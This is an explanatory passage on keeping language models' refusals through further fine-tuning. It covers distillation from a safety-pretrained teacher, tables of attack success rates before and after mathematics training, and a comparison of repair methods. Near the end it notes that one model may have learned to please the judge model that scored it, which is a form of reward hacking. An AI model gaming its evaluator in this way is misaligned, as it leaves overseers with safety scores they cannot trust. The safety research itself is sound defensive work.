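$$\text{forward: } q(a) - p(a), \qquad \text{reverse: } p(a)\left[\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)} + D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\right]$$

The factor $p(a)$ makes reverse KL slow to teach responses that are unlikely under the student. If the only choices are "Sorry" and "Sure", and the teacher says "Sorry" with probability 0.9 and the student with probability 0.001, the gradient from forward KL is about a hundred times larger. Strauss and colleagues confirmed the difference with new programming tools, not refusals. Their result suggests that forward KL would suit a student that hardly ever refuses, while SafeSteer's reverse KL suits assistants that already refuse. Li, An and colleagues say their method isn't meant for models with only pretraining.

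### Passing safety to a larger model

A safe teacher can be less capable than its student. SafeLM-1.7B learned safety during pretraining, from web pages that its developers had rewritten as safer text, refusals or educational articles. It is a weak model, but it retains its refusals unusually well when trained further. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether other models could acquire this durability from it.

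Their students were the pretrained models SmolLM2-1.7B (SafeLM's ordinary counterpart) and two larger Llamas. Each student continued prompts from SafeLM's safety data while SafeLM corrected it token by token, and also trained on ordinary instruction and safety examples to keep its general ability. The Llamas split text into different tokens from SafeLM, so the researchers first had to match up the stretches of text that the two models split differently. They then trained every model on school mathematics, which often weakens refusals, and tested it again. The table gives average attack success rates on four benchmarks.

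| Student | How it learned safety | Before mathematics (%) | After mathematics (%) | Average ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Ordinary safety training | 2.58 | 14.16 | 48.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | On-policy, ordinary safe teacher | 1.78 | 15.82 | 48.1 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | SafeLM's own text | 0.31 | 15.47 | 46.5 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | On-policy, SafeLM | 0.16 | 5.16 | 48.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary safety training | 0.55 | 18.74 | 51.3 |
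| Llama-3.2-3B | On-policy, SafeLM | 1.70 | 11.57 | 51.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary safety training | 0.47 | 16.66 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | On-policy, SafeLM | 0.44 | 11.86 | 54.5 |

After the same assistant training, SafeLM rose only from 0.16% to 0.80%, but its average ability was 27.4%. The students therefore gained some of its durability without its weakness at other tasks. All of them looked safe before the mathematics training, so a developer who tested only then would have missed the difference.

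The second row is a control. On-policy distillation from an ordinary safe teacher did not improve durability, so the choice of teacher matters. The third row suggests that the student also has to train on text it generates, but the researchers also changed the direction of the KL divergence, so either change could explain the result.

The protection was limited. When harmful examples made up a tenth of the mathematics data, the SmolLM2 student gave harmful answers to 51.0% of the requests in another test, compared with 57.4% after ordinary safety training. When they made up a fifth or more, the two were about equally unsafe, while SafeLM stayed much safer.

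### Choosing a repair

| Repair | What the developer needs | Training | Effect on ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging with the starting model | An aligned starting model with the same architecture | None | Undoes part of what the student learned |
| Safety vector (RESTA) | Aligned and unaligned models with the student's architecture | A short run to make the unaligned model | Usually small, but severe in some formats |
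| ROPD | The aligned original, harmful prompts and task examples | About 15 minutes for a model of 7 to 9 billion parameters | Small in chat format |
| SafeSteer | A student that can already refuse, and a few hundred prompts | One pass over 100 prompts | Within a point, or up to 4.5 points with random sampling |
| On-policy from SafeLM | A safety-pretrained teacher and its training prompts | A full distillation run | None on average, or a small gain |

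A student can evidently learn to refuse from its teacher when the training prompts warrant refusal. If the aligned original is available, ROPD is the most natural choice. A developer whose student can still refuse when told to may not need a teacher's probabilities. Lee, Park and colleagues report that on Qwen3-0.6B, ThinkSafe produced a safer model than on-policy distillation in much less time, with comparable reasoning.

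Another option needs neither an aligned original nor a teacher. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, make 30 randomly altered copies of a reasoning model at each step, score their answers for safety and helpfulness, and move the weights toward the better copies. With $g$ for that direction, $\alpha$ for the learning rate and $\lambda$ for a strength that the developer sets, each step changes the weights by

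$$\alpha\,\big[\,g - \lambda\,(\theta - \theta_{\text{start}})\,\big]$$

The second term works like a small merge at every step, pulling the model back toward its weights from before the repair to preserve its reasoning ability. With only 30 training prompts, this made VibeThinker-3B safer and kept most of its accuracy in mathematics. But the same language model scored the answers in training and in the final test, so VibeThinker may partly have learned to give answers that score well with that particular model.

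Of the methods in the table, only distillation from SafeLM is meant to produce safety that survives further training. If a method copies the original assistant's refusals, the copied refusals are probably just as easy to lose. ROPD's teacher in the Llama experiments was Llama-2-7B-Chat, which lost many of its refusals after ten steps of training on harmless summaries. A developer who repairs a student by copying refusals should do so after all other training, and repeat the safety tests whenever anyone trains the model again.
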